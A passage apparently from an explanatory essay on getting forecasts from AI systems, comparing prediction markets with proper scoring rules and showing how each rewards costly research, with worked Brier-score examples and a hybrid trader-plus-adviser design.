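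Osipov and Osipov have not tested the design, and it works only if others can verify the evidence and most traders know only what is public, so that no single trader can keep the price wrong. A trader with evidence on both sides may release it in pieces, profiting as the price rises and again as it falls, though all of it should come out eventually. If two traders hold pieces of evidence that move the price only in combination, neither has a reason to post. Osipov and Osipov also concede that if one party controls all the traders, the market becomes a single player trading against the market maker. A market filled with copies of one AI might come close to this.

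### What profit does better

All these designs require someone to choose the questions, pick the forecasters and decide how much to pay. A market needs much less of this. The fund's AI would spend up to $4,500 on finding the merger evidence because it expects to make that much from it. If it had to publish its findings before trading, it would expect to make nothing and wouldn't look, so the research depends on some secrecy.

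The fund also doesn't need to know in advance which traders are well informed. Traders with strong evidence buy more, which gives their opinions more weight, as happened with the best-informed students in Palan and colleagues' coin-jar experiment. But an AI with a small budget can't move the price far however much it knows, and a rich trader can move it a long way even when wrong.

Galanis and Mikhalishchev compare a market with a poll that averages traders' opinions after they have had the chance to buy information. As information gets cheaper, the poll improves gradually. The market can improve suddenly, because a small fall in cost can be enough to make some trader investigate whenever the price has settled at the wrong value. They prove that this always happens for exactly those contracts where the market is more accurate than the poll whatever the starting beliefs.

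Traders may also spend too much on information. Galanis and Mikhalishchev cite work by Pavan and colleagues in which cheaper information leads traders to over-invest in it. They also cite experiments in which people bought too much information, yet prices still failed to reflect all of it. In the fund example, spending $4,500 to learn about the merger an hour before everyone else could be worthwhile for the trader but useless to anyone making a real decision.

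### Can a score pay for research?

A proper score pays more for better information. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5, and research would move the forecast to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The expected Brier loss falls from 0.25 to 0.16. If the fund pays $10,000 per unit of Brier loss avoided, the research is worth $900 to the forecaster. If the research costs $1,500, the fund has to pay at least $16,667 per unit to cover it. Multiplying the score by a positive constant doesn't change the incentive to report honestly. *Tell Me Why* uses the same calculation to cover the cost of writing explanations.

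The choice of scoring rule also affects the incentive to do research, and Frongillo and Waggoner describe recent work on designing rules that reward effort as strongly as possible. Suppose the fund can pay at most $1 for a forecast. If it pays $1 minus the Brier loss, the research above is worth 9 cents to the forecaster. If it instead pays $1 whenever the forecast is on the correct side of 0.5, the research raises the expected payment from 50 cents to 80 cents, so it is worth 30 cents. This second rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 0.8 expects the same payment from reporting 0.6. The fund therefore gets more research but a less informative answer. It could add a small Brier payment so that reporting the exact belief pays best.

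In training, the developer can deduct points for each search or calculation, so that the AI learns to look for evidence only when it is likely to improve the forecast enough to make up for the deduction. Ye and colleagues' model learned to find somewhat better articles when its main reward was a Brier score. But the developer has to decide how much accuracy is worth on each question, and a score gives the AI no reason to investigate a question that nobody has asked. A trader looks for such questions itself, because it can profit from a wrong price.

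The fund could use both rewards. The trader would search for mispriced contracts and keep its profit, but would have to hand over its evidence after a fixed delay. An adviser rewarded only for accuracy would then pass the evidence on to the managers. If the trader behaved like Kyle's insider, it would finish buying just before the deadline. A shorter delay would get the evidence to the managers sooner, but there would be less noise trading to hide the trader's orders, so the trader would make less profit to pay for the search.
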